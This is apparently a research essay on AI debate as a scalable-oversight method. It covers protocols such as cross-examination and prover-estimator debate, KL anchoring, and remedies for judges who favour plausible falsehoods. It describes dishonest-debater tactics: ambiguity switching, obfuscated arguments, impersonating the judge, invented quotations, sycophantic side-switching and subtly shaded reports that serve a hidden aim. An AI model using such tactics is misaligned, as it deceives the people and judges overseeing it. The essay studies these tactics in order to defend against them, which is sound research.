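The rules could instead give every debater a fixed list of questions. Asking which cases the description rules out is useful for many puzzles and doesn't hint at the answer. Asking "Why might the obvious answer be wrong?" is riskier, since it encourages clever falsehoods as readily as unintuitive truths. It would probably do harm in the altered riddles of Fascendini and colleagues, where models already invented tricks that were not there. A developer can easily test each question by sampling the reference model with and without it and counting the clever falsehoods and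 unintuitive truths.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran between people at OpenAI in late 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles, and one debater defended a wrong answer. In free-form debates, that debater often ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. When the researchers made the debaters argue about one claim at a time, dishonest debaters used ambiguity instead.

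One puzzle involved a floating iceberg that contains a large air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, more of it ends up below the waterline, but that does not make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the water would spill only if the volume below the waterline increased, which it does not. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the latest challenge, and the honest debater could not reliably counter this by explaining the switch in a short statement.

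Barnes and colleagues devised cross-examination to counter this. A debater may question copies of the opponent, taken from just after the opponent made a claim. The copies have no access to the rest of the debate, so they cannot fit their answers to a later challenge. If they usually answer "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the inference that the water spills. If they usually answer "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If their answers disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

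The researchers offer only informal evidence that cross-examination works with people, saying that it seemed promising in several examples. They also concede that some mix of evasion and inconsistency might defeat it. In the theoretical model, where debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which is almost certainly larger.

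Allowing clarifying questions can let an anchored critic replace one very unusual remark with two fairly ordinary ones. Against the two-thirds answer in the random-host puzzle, the critic can ask whether the count includes games in which the host reveals the car. If so, the count includes games that the description rules out. If not, 200 games remain and switching wins 100 of them. If the reference model asks such a question one time in twenty and, after getting the answer, draws the right conclusion one time in twenty, the rebuttal's reference probability is one in 400, compared with one in 10,000 in the earlier rare-rebuttal example. At β = 0.1, the critic then uses the rebuttal 73% of the time instead of 10%. The figure rises to 98% if the rules require every critic to ask a clarifying question.

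The rule could hurt an honest anchored debater because it lets the questioner put the same question to about ten copies and choose which answer the judge sees. An anchored debater keeps some of the reference's habits, so a few of its copies may give the familiar wrong answer. If 5% of them do, a dishonest opponent who asks ten copies will get at least one wrong answer to quote about 40% of the time. Showing the judge how many copies gave each answer would remove most of this danger and still expose a liar who has no settled position.

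### Following one branch of a long argument

In recursive debate, each argument consists of a few smaller claims. The debaters pick one disputed claim, argue only about it in the next round, and repeat this until the judge can settle the remaining claim.

This greatly reduces the penalty an anchored debater faces for a long argument. If each claim rests on four others and the argument is three levels deep, writing it all out takes 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 supporting claims, while following one branch takes 12. If every claim adds one nat of surprise, the penalty at β = 0.05 falls from 4.2 to 0.6, which is less than the reward for a win. However, a dishonest debater with an equally long argument gets the same reduction.

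Recursion also allows obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into claims so difficult that the opponent knows one is false but cannot tell which. For example, a quick test can prove that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. A liar who insists that it is prime can choose a number X and claim that there are no factors below X and none from X upwards. At least one claim is false, but a critic who could always identify a false one could use that ability to factor the number, and for some numbers of this size no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

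If the judge accepts any argument in which the critic finds no flaw, the liar wins. A lie succeeded in a similar way earlier, when an anchored critic seldom gave the rebuttal.

### Doubting a claim without finding its flaw

Prover-estimator debate, the format that Guan and Hou tried to train, replaces the critic with an estimator. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which the estimator gives each of the prover's smaller claims a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins. In the factoring example, the estimator can doubt both of the liar's claims, and the liar has no good way to show that either probability is wrong.

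Under the guarantee, an honest prover can beat any estimator if it splits a true claim, in a stable way, into parts that it can solve. The guarantee also covers an honest estimator, which wins on average against a dishonest prover while using about as much computation as the prover does. The main results apply to questions where either answer, if correct, has a proof that a verifier with access to human judgement could check within a time limit.

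"Stable" means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not overturn the original claim. Suppose an argument depends on ten independent steps. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%. If it gives each step 95%, the conclusion's probability falls to about 60%. People can rarely tell a 95% probability from a 99% one, so the protocol rejects arguments that depend on such differences, even when they are true. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

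This format helps an anchored critic because the reference model may very rarely produce a precise rebuttal, but it commonly gives low probabilities. The burden moves to the prover, who needs only one stable way of splitting the claim, though the reference may seldom find it. If the usual sound argument has a reference probability of one in a million and the only stable version has one in a hundred million, requiring stability adds 4.6 nats.

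An unintuitive argument can be stable. Counting the games in the random-host puzzle gives a result that surprises people, but it takes only a few steps, each easy to confirm. A long chain of familiar steps can be much less stable. So the stability rule, unlike the anchor, does not in itself count against unfamiliar arguments.

### Checking a claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater splits a claim into smaller ones and states which are true. The second debater either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors or picks one of the smaller claims for the next round.

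In their example, a claim holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose the first debater says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so the debater has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks at random from the two-thirds will therefore find a misdescribed paper at least a quarter of the time. But if the debater says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error reverses the result, and the critic would have to check all 50. The rules let the critic reject an argument that so few errors would overturn.

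Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity as 4 in the two-thirds case. The chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 4 at each level, so it is at least 1 in 64 over three levels. About 290 debates give a 99% chance of catching the lie at least once. By comparison, checking every final claim would take about 970,000 checks if each level had 99 papers or similar items. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only the answers to its questions.

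The critic needs no insight to choose a claim here, because the structure of the argument determines the probability of picking each one, and a program could do the picking. Anchoring the critic to a human-level model would then do little harm, since the critic no longer has to think of a rare rebuttal.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. But the proof covers a game without KL penalties, and honesty may have only a small advantage in a single debate. If a lie fails only one time in 64, the win gap is 1.6 points, which at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of truth by about 1.4. A developer could raise the gap to about 99 points by making the first debater win or lose all 290 debates together. However, if the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims, an honest debater would win all 290 only about 5% of the time, so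 a usable version would have to allow some failures.

### Evidence that the judge can check

Evidence that a judge can verify may help true arguments win more than it helps false ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this on programming problems and grid puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no clear difference for the other two pairs.

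In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, the critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge would work through it. In the other pairs, once a critic had spoken, the judges checked much less and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Every pair also had either both of these conditions or neither, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

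If the judge checks a claim, it matters less whether the claim sounds familiar. Suppose the human-level model argues for a truth 10,000 times less often than for a rival falsehood, and that arguing for the truth wins 60% of the time while arguing for the falsehood wins 50%. At β = 0.05, the anchored debater almost never argues for the truth. If checking changes these win rates to 90% and 20%, it argues for the truth about 99% of the time.

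Tools can also reduce the penalty for making the argument. In the random-host puzzle, a debater could ask a program to simulate the game. Suppose the reference model makes this request one time in fifty and, once the output shows that switching wins half the time, gives the right answer nine times in ten. The penalty for the whole argument is then 4.0 nats, because the program's output, which the debater did not write, adds nothing to it.

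A liar can request a simulation of the wrong problem, one in which the host knows where the car is. The program will correctly report that switching wins two times in three, which makes the false answer look verified. The judge or the opponent therefore has to check the request as well as the result. A tool that checks quotations has a similar weakness, since it can confirm that a passage is genuine but not that it is representative. It would still have stopped Kenton and colleagues' critic from inventing quotations.

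Elasky and colleagues point out that verified quotations also help less when the judge can already see the passage. Tools may be able to check little when the question is about values or long-term plans.

### The last word and the cost of a failed objection

Speaking last helps a debater whether or not it is right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tested four debater models on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. In some debates the models took turns, so the second speaker had read the first speaker's latest statement, and in others both wrote at the same time. When they took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker by a wide margin in all but one of the six pairings.

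Simultaneous statements remove this advantage. Barnes and colleagues also wanted them because the debater who decides how to break a problem down can mislead the judge with claims that are individually true. An honest debater who only attacks that framework seems to do worse than one who presents their own argument. They therefore had both sides build a case and then attack the other side's.

An anchored debater may be at a disadvantage when both debaters write at once, because it cannot use the opponent's latest statement as a prompt. If the right rebuttal has a reference probability of one in 100 after the opponent's lie and one in 10,000 before it, writing before seeing the lie adds 4.6 nats. A sensible compromise is to let the debaters respond to each other first and make only the final statements simultaneous. That would also prevent the tactic in Wells and colleagues' experiment, where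 the critic waited to denounce a solution until nobody could reply.

An extra turn for rebuttal is less certain to help. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, which involved no training, removing rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply helped only when they had weakened the judge. An objection can prompt an honest debater to supply a missing step with little effort, but it can also prompt a liar to mount a defence.

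Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them, and one possible restriction is to fine the critic for objections that fail. If a successful objection earns 1 and a failed one costs f, an objection that wins with probability w has an average reward of

w − f × (1 − w) = (1 + f) × w − f.

A fine of f multiplies the difference in expected reward between any two objections by 1 + f. A fine of 0.5 therefore has the same effect on the critic's choice between a precise rebuttal and a bluff as dividing β by 1.5. This helps exploits as well as sound rebuttals.

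The fine has a new effect only if the critic can also concede. If conceding earns nothing, an unanchored critic should object only when its chance of winning exceeds f/(1 + f), which is one half when f is 1. That threshold deters weak attacks on true answers when they would usually lose, but the critic will still make a poor objection if the judge finds an unintuitive truth so implausible that the objection wins 70% of the time. Elasky and colleagues get a similar effect without a fine by letting the critic agree with the proposer and allowing both to win.

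### Judges who start with the wrong answer

These rules can't do much if the judge's first belief decides the verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues measured how often debate changes such beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They analysed responses from 507 people across several experiments on ten scientific and technological developments. For example, a participant might first say whether supersonic aircraft exist, then choose between two statements about American policy towards supersonic flights in the 1970s. The participant then read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued each side, and chose again.

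In the basic debate experiment, the accuracy of the 92 participants rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one statement produced no improvement. The most relevant group is the 45 people who began with the false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, but this change was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The debate seems to have persuaded many of them, though more than half still chose the false statement.

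The last two columns use the results to estimate roughly the lowest reference probability at which the truth would draw level with the falsehood. When both debaters choose their answers, the truth's advantage is its win rate against the falsehood minus 50 percentage points.

| Judge | Verdicts for the truth | At β = 0.05 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who began with the false belief | 44.4% | 3 times as common as the falsehood | 260 times as common |
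| One person, whole group | 57.6% | 5 times rarer | 2,000 times rarer |
| Majority of three people | 62.5% | 12 times rarer | 270,000 times rarer |
| Three people, weighted by confidence | 65.3% | 21 times rarer | 4 million times rarer |

Weakening the anchor helps in the lower three rows and hurts in the first, where the judge usually prefers the falsehood. Voting may improve results with little extra effort because independent errors partly cancel, but the researchers formed these groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so their errors may not be independent. The 57.6% also has a standard error of about 5 points, so a single judge may barely favour the truth.

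Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small Gemma model from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 declined from 13.1% to 8.1%. Those instructions also told the models to answer from the assigned perspective, which may partly explain why they resisted changing their answers.

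The experiment used facts that most people don't know but that were probably in the debaters' training data. It therefore shows how judges respond to a true argument that a model can readily make, but not how they would respond to one that the reference model rarely produces.

The same team's earlier study of opinion questions suggests that a judge's beliefs can affect which side debaters choose. The researchers told each model about a judge whose views conflicted with its own, then let it choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge was likely to favour. If a judge leans towards a plausible falsehood, debaters who choose freely may both defend it, even if they aren't anchored to a human-level model.

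Assigning the answers avoids this, but the arguments may still make little difference. In that earlier study's simultaneous debates, the AI judge's verdicts on the same question agreed about 85% of the time, whichever models argued each side. Asking judges to score argument quality might not help either, because another model rated the debaters' arguments as clearer and more relevant when they contradicted the debaters' own beliefs.

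*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a rule for judges who make predictable mistakes. The critic may overrule the judge's answers to a small fraction of questions. An argument wins only if it would survive any set of changes within that limit, so a falsehood that depends on a few common misconceptions loses.

The right fraction is hard to choose because people might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet but half of the questions that trained debaters steer them towards. A limit based on everyday questions could then badly underestimate the errors in debates. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to raise the limit until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little.

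The rule also threatens unintuitive truths, because a dishonest critic can overrule the one correct judgement on which a true argument depends. The honest debater therefore needs several independent routes to the same answer, which in the random-host puzzle could be a count, a simulation and an algebraic proof. Anchoring penalises each route. If each has a reference probability of one in a hundred regardless of what came before it, the penalty for presenting all three is 0.69 of a win at β = 0.05, compared with 0.23 for one.

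## Which changes to the anchor reduce the tilt, and what do they cost?

Besides improving the debate rules, a developer can change the penalty or the reference model. In the earlier example with three arguments, at β = 0.1, the ideally trained debater argued for the truth 0.2% of the time and the plausible falsehood 99.8% of the time, and it almost never used the judge exploit. A good change would make the debater in this example argue for the truth more often without making it use the exploit more often. The percentages below are derived from theory, since nobody appears to have tried these changes on anchored debaters.

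### Weakening the anchor in stages

Lowering β to 0.025 raises the truth's share to 68% but also raises the exploit's to 28%, and lowering it further makes the exploit dominant. A developer could instead start with a strong anchor and weaken it gradually. The debater would then move from the falsehood to the truth and then to the exploit, so the benefit depends on stopping before it reaches the exploit.

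If a developer weakens the anchor gradually, training will probably find the truth before the exploit, which is a thousand times rarer in the example. The developer could track accuracy on questions with known answers and stop lowering β when accuracy peaks. But the best β differs between questions, so the value that works best on these questions may be wrong for questions whose answers can't be checked.

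A very weak anchor also makes a debater's arguments less varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* considers a model that can't represent the ideal policy exactly, so training must end at some other policy the model can reach. Suppose one reachable policy uses many arguments, wins 90% of the time and has a divergence of 2 nats, while another repeats a single argument, wins 91% and has a divergence of 12 nats. The second scores higher when β is below 0.001, because the extra percentage point of win rate then outweighs the extra 10 nats of divergence.

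### Replacing the reference with the current debater

Another option is to train the debater until it settles, make it the new reference, and train again. Each round multiplies an argument's probability by exp(w/β) before rescaling. After k rounds the probabilities are therefore proportional to

ρ(a) × exp( k × w(a)/β ),

which is the best mix for an anchor of strength β/k to the original reference. With β = 0.1 in every round, the example gives:

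| Rounds completed | Truth | Falsehood | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 4% | 96% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| 4 | 68% | 4% | 28% |
| 5 | 36% | 0.1% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.03% | almost none | 99.97% |

Replacing the reference is thus a slow way of weakening the anchor, and one that is easy to overlook because β never changes.

Replacing the reference each round lets errors accumulate in two ways. If the judge leans five points towards a falsehood, each round multiplies the odds of truth by 0.61, and ten rounds cut them by a factor of about 150. Training can also drop an argument by chance, because the debater doesn't sample it. The original reference would still give that argument its old probability, but a replacement gives it almost none, which penalises the debater for using it again. After several rounds the reference may no longer argue like a person, which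 was the reason for having it.

### Anchoring the style and freeing the argument

The KL divergence splits into a part for the choice of argument and a part for its wording. A developer could penalise only the second part. The debater could then make an unusual claim, as long as it used ordinary wording.

Penalising the debater only for presentation limits exploits only if they are matters of style. Suppose the exploit in the example is a trick of presentation, such as writing the judge's approval into the text. The reference attaches it to one argument in a billion, and it raises any argument's win rate to 95%. Under this penalty, the debater always argues the truth, even at β = 0.1, and almost never adds the trick. At β = 0.01 it still adds the trick to only 0.3% of its arguments. But if the exploit is an argument in its own right, such as a clever fallacy in plain prose, the penalty doesn't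 apply to it and the debater uses it every time.

Exempting the cited evidence from the anchor as well would remove the penalty for inventing quotations, so the developer should probably exempt only evidence that a tool has checked.

One change is to loosen the anchor only at certain tokens. *Se-DPO* (2026) makes this possible by giving each token its own β, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference at that token. Choosing where to loosen the anchor is harder. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes lifting the penalty on "critical tokens", where a mistake nearly always ruins the final answer and the pre-trained model is unusually uncertain. In its experiments, these tokens appeared where a model had to process numbers with more digits than it had seen in pre-training.

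That rule would often leave the penalty on an unintuitive truth, because the reference may be confidently wrong. If one token decides between the two arguments and the reference picks the falsehood 9,999 times in 10,000, it shows almost no uncertainty, so the penalty stays. A debate developer would want the opposite of the method in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which keeps the anchor on the tokens that matter most to the reasoning and lifts it on redundant ones once a text exceeds a length limit, where a separate penalty discourages padding.

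The closest experiment suggests that exempting the answer from the anchor is risky if the answer is still rewarded directly. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics without an answer key. A model answered each question eight times, and each answer earned a higher reward when more of the other attempts agreed with it. Under the ordinary version of this training, models eventually gave the same answer to whole batches of different questions. Divergence from the reference model rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning. The paper's explanation is that the penalty adds up over tokens, so changing a short answer incurs far less of it than changing a long chain of reasoning.

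Their remedy masks the answer tokens from the reward update, so that the reward can change the answer only by changing the reasoning. Training stayed stable with the full mask and when they restored a quarter of the reward on the answer tokens, but it gradually degraded at half and quickly collapsed at three-quarters. Without the mask, average scores fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points on the three models tested.

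Ye and colleagues do not isolate the effect of lifting the KL penalty on the answer. Their main formula keeps that penalty, while their proofs remove both the penalty and the reward on the answer. Their reward also comes from counting the model's final answers, including extra ones it gives after comparing pairs of its solutions, whereas a debate judge assesses the argument itself. Still, a debater with an anchored argument but an unanchored claim would have a similar shortcut, since it could name whichever answer the judge tends to accept and attach the usual kind of reasoning.

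### Exempting the critic

Anchoring only the proposer lets the critic use rare rebuttals without a penalty. In the earlier example of a false claim with a rare rebuttal, an unanchored critic gives the rebuttal every time. If the reference model makes the true and false claims equally often, a proposer anchored at β = 0.1 then makes the false claim less than 1% of the time, compared with 79% when the critic is anchored too.

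Exempting the critic solves the problem of rare rebuttals, but not of rare true claims. If the reference makes the true claim 10,000 times less often than the false one, the first speaker still lies 98% of the time. The critic catches the lies, but the speaker's own penalty for making the true claim outweighs the extra wins it would bring.

It also requires some other restraint on the critic. In the example where a critic had four replies to choose from, an unanchored critic would impersonate the judge every time. Word limits, quotation checks and penalties for failed objections all work regardless of how common a tactic is. Kenton and colleagues, for example, penalised each excess word. But none of these would stop a short, confident bluff that contains no quotation.

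The main protection against bluffs is a judge that checks claims. Elasky and colleagues found that neither the judge's general ability nor the gap between the critic's skill at solving problems and its skill at checking them predicted whether a critic would help. A developer should therefore test the critic and judge directly, on questions with known answers, before freeing the critic from the anchor. The test should measure whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's objections. The developer should repeat it during training in case the critic learns to discourage checking.

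If one model plays both roles, as in the Google DeepMind experiments, it may also use tactics it learned as an unanchored critic when it proposes answers. The penalty on its proposals would discourage only tactics that are rare in the reference model's proposals.

### Other ways to measure distance

A developer could also replace the KL divergence with another measure. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have largely overlooked using alternatives to keep models from losing skills and solutions during training. For debate, the choice mainly determines how steeply the penalty rises as an argument becomes rarer.

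Some alternatives hardly penalise rarity. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, for example, compares each distribution with the average of the two and can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.1, the whole penalty is therefore at most 0.07 of a win. The penalty for always arguing the truth is only 0.003 higher than for always arguing the falsehood, so the truth is no longer handicapped. However, the exploit also loses its handicap and makes up almost all the output. Huang and colleagues' theorem about fixed KL penalties also covers the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

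Reversing the KL divergence, as GRPO does token by token, has a similar effect. Other divergences penalise rarity more severely than the usual KL penalty. Under the chi-squared divergence, always using an argument with reference probability ρ incurs a penalty of β × (1/ρ − 1). In the example, the penalty for the true argument equals the reward from about 100,000 wins, which is large enough to stop debaters from relying on either the exploit or the truth.

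A cap on probability ratios is more promising. The debater can pursue wins freely, but it cannot give any argument more than C times the probability that the reference gives it. The best policy under this cap is Taylor's quantilizer using the top fraction 1/C, with arguments ranked by how often they win.

With C at one million, the truth therefore gets 99.9% of the output, as it did with the quantilizer. The truth keeps a majority for any C between 500,000 and 500 million, a far wider range than with the anchor. The size of the win gap also no longer matters. When the truth won 75% of the time instead of 80%, no value of β put it ahead, but the cap gives the same result in both cases. In the example with four replies, the critic gives the precise rebuttal 99% of the time under a cap of one million.

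A cap's advantage disappears if exploits are as common as unintuitive truths, because a cap, like the anchor, measures only rarity. The advantage also depends entirely on the judge's ranking of the arguments, so a judge who prefers the falsehood by one point would exclude the truth as completely as one who prefers it by fifty. Real training might also fail to detect a small lead.

A program could enforce a cap of C by penalising any text whose log-probability is more than ln C higher under the debater than under the reference. For a cap of one million, ln C is about 13.8. The clipping in common training algorithms only limits each update relative to a recent version of the model, so the total drift can still grow. The pixel game with quantilizers offers some support for limits like this cap, but random evidence in that game usually favoured the truth.

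### Paying more for rare answers

A developer can keep the anchor unchanged and increase the reward for rare answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides an answer's reward by the probability that the model currently gives that answer. This cancels the advantage that common answers have in ordinary training. In the idealised theory without an anchor, the model ends up giving each answer with a probability proportional to its original reward.

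The method worked well on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose questions each have many valid answers. The table shows how many of those answers the trained model produced.

| Task | Standard GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding causal graphs that fit the data | 16% | 44% |
| Rebuilding 3D structures from a top-down view | 32% | 90% |
| Finding logical rules that fit observations | 10% | 61% |

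Proportional sharing would give the truth 36%, the falsehood 22% and the exploit 42%, regardless of the arguments' reference probabilities. Adding an anchor with β = 0.1 changes these shares only to 34%, 35% and 31%. The truth's share is therefore far above its usual 0.2%, but the exploit gains even more. Proportional sharing also favours arguments that come in many versions. With no anchor and ten separate exploits that each win 95% of the time, the truth's share falls to 7%.

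In practice the method can boost only answers that the model has already produced. It estimates frequencies from groups of 4 to 64 samples, and a true answer that the model gives once in a million samples will almost never appear in a group that small. It also sets a floor on the estimated frequency, because very small estimates make training unstable. The floors tested ranged from 0.01, which caps the boost at 100 times, to 0.2, which caps it at 5 times.

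MARA, a bonus for good but rare answers proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues, changes the rewards so that the best policy spreads its output over all the high-reward answers. The conference version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), reports that MARA improves diversity and performance in language models and models that design molecules, with either forward or reverse KL divergence.

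A simple version of this remedy would give the debater a bonus of β × ln(1/ρ(a)) for every argument that wins more than 75% of the time. This cancels the anchor's penalty for always making that argument. At β = 0.1, the falsehood gets no bonus and almost vanishes. The truth and the exploit both get the bonus, but the exploit makes up 82% of the output and the truth only 18%.

Both remedies rely on a reward that separates correct answers from wrong ones. In HypoSpace, a program checks each answer, so any rare answer that is rewarded deserves support. A debate judge, however, may reward a rare trick as readily as a correct answer. The paper on inverse probability scaling warns more generally that greater diversity can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward favours them.

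Huang and colleagues use a second model, the coach, to prompt methods that might otherwise rarely appear. For each question, the coach writes several short suggested approaches, without calculations or answers, and the model in training tries them all. A further term balances how quickly it learns each method. This improved scores by up to 13.4 percentage points, but the balancing uses solutions already known to be correct. The coach's suggestions could be useful in debate without that term. If the reference model were also given them, a suggestion to check which cases the description rules out would lower the penalty for a sound argument, much as a question from the judge would.

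### Choosing a better-informed reference

The changes so far affect a rare truth and a rare exploit in the same way unless something else distinguishes them. A better reference can make only the truth less rare. If the truth's reference probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and nothing else changes, its share at β = 0.1 rises from 0.2% to 67%. The exploit's share stays below 0.001%.

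The reference would still argue the falsehood ten times as often as the truth, but it only needs to produce the sound argument often enough for the judge's preference to outweigh that tilt. A developer might get such a reference by training it to imitate people who had time and a search engine, or by letting it reason at length before it answers.

The gain shrinks if the new reference model also produces falsehoods more readily. If the falsehood becomes ten times as common too, the truth gets only 17%. Better-informed arguments may also be harder for the judge to follow, which would weaken one of the reasons for anchoring to a human-level model.

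How uncertain an anchor is in unfamiliar situations can matter as much as what it has learned. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots anchored to a reference model of expert behaviour. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the usual neural-network reference put nearly all its probability on a narrow range of actions, which were often poor. The KL penalty for choosing a different action grows with the inverse square of the reference's spread, so halving the spread quadruples the penalty. The penalty was therefore strongest in the situations least like the demonstrations, where the reference was least reliable.

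Rudner and colleagues replaced the reference with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. Robots trained this way learned more reliably and outperformed those trained with leading methods on a range of walking and hand-manipulation tasks. The team also argues that setting a minimum spread for the reference would not be enough, because it needs to become less certain specifically in unfamiliar situations.

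Flattening the reference model's probabilities on every question is equivalent to weakening the anchor, because taking their square root has the same effect on which argument is most likely as halving β. The benefit comes from flattening them only on questions where the reference model is uncertain. This wouldn't correct common misconceptions, because the model is unlikely to be uncertain about a falsehood that appears thousands of times in its training data.

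### Would an accurate reference make the debater honest?

A model that can answer a question correctly can still argue for a wrong answer or present true facts selectively. Anchoring to a knowledgeable but slanted reference model would penalise a debater for dropping the slant. A more knowledgeable reference should produce sound arguments more often, but it may still use falsehoods where they would work better.

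Even an accurate reference may not be enough to stop a debater from slanting its reports. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debate about a long computation in which one debater reports the probability of each step's result. An opponent can challenge a report, and the judge settles the challenge by consulting an oracle, which stands for human judgement or another trusted source. The paper shows that the first debater can shade its reports slightly, to hint at something outside the question, with almost no effect on its chance of winning. For example, a debater could correctly show that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance.

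The obvious fix is to reward the debater for staying close to the oracle's probabilities. Holland and colleagues argue that this is insufficient in general, because what the debater gains from its hidden aim can outweigh what it loses by misreporting. They don't prove this as a separate theorem, but a small calculation supports it. Suppose the true probability is one half, and shading a report by Δ earns the debater g × Δ towards its hidden aim. For small Δ the KL penalty is about 2β × Δ², so the best amount of shading is

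Δ = g / (4β).

With g = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that is 2.5 percentage points. A stronger anchor reduces the shading but never removes it, because for a very small departure from the anchor, the penalty is smaller than the gain.

Holland and colleagues instead let the opponent object when the reports over the last W rounds lean consistently in one direction, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. Under the paper's assumptions, a debater that reports without shading wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, while one whose shading is large enough to detect wins at most once in 150. The smallest detectable shading shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√W, but a longer window gives the judge more to check. The guarantee covers only persistent shading in one direction, and the whole analysis concerns a debater that already has a hidden aim.

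| Option | What it changes | Does it also help exploits? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower β | Shrinks every handicap | Yes, and they win below some β | Theory; weak anchors are common |
| Replace the reference | Weakens the anchor each round | Yes, and errors accumulate | Derivation only |
| Anchor style only | Frees the choice of argument | Yes, unless they are matters of style | Indirect: Ye and colleagues |
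| Exempt the critic | Makes rare rebuttals affordable | Yes, the critic's | Indirect: Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues |
| Reversed KL or Jensen–Shannon | Makes rarity nearly free | Yes, greatly | Theory |
| Cap on probability ratios | Limits each argument's growth | Only those common enough to fit under the cap | Theory; pixel games |
| Pay more for rare answers | Offsets rarity in the reward | Yes, if the judge rewards them | Good where a program checks answers |
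| Better-informed reference | Makes sound arguments less rare | Not unless it also makes them more common | Indirect: robots, in Rudner and colleagues |
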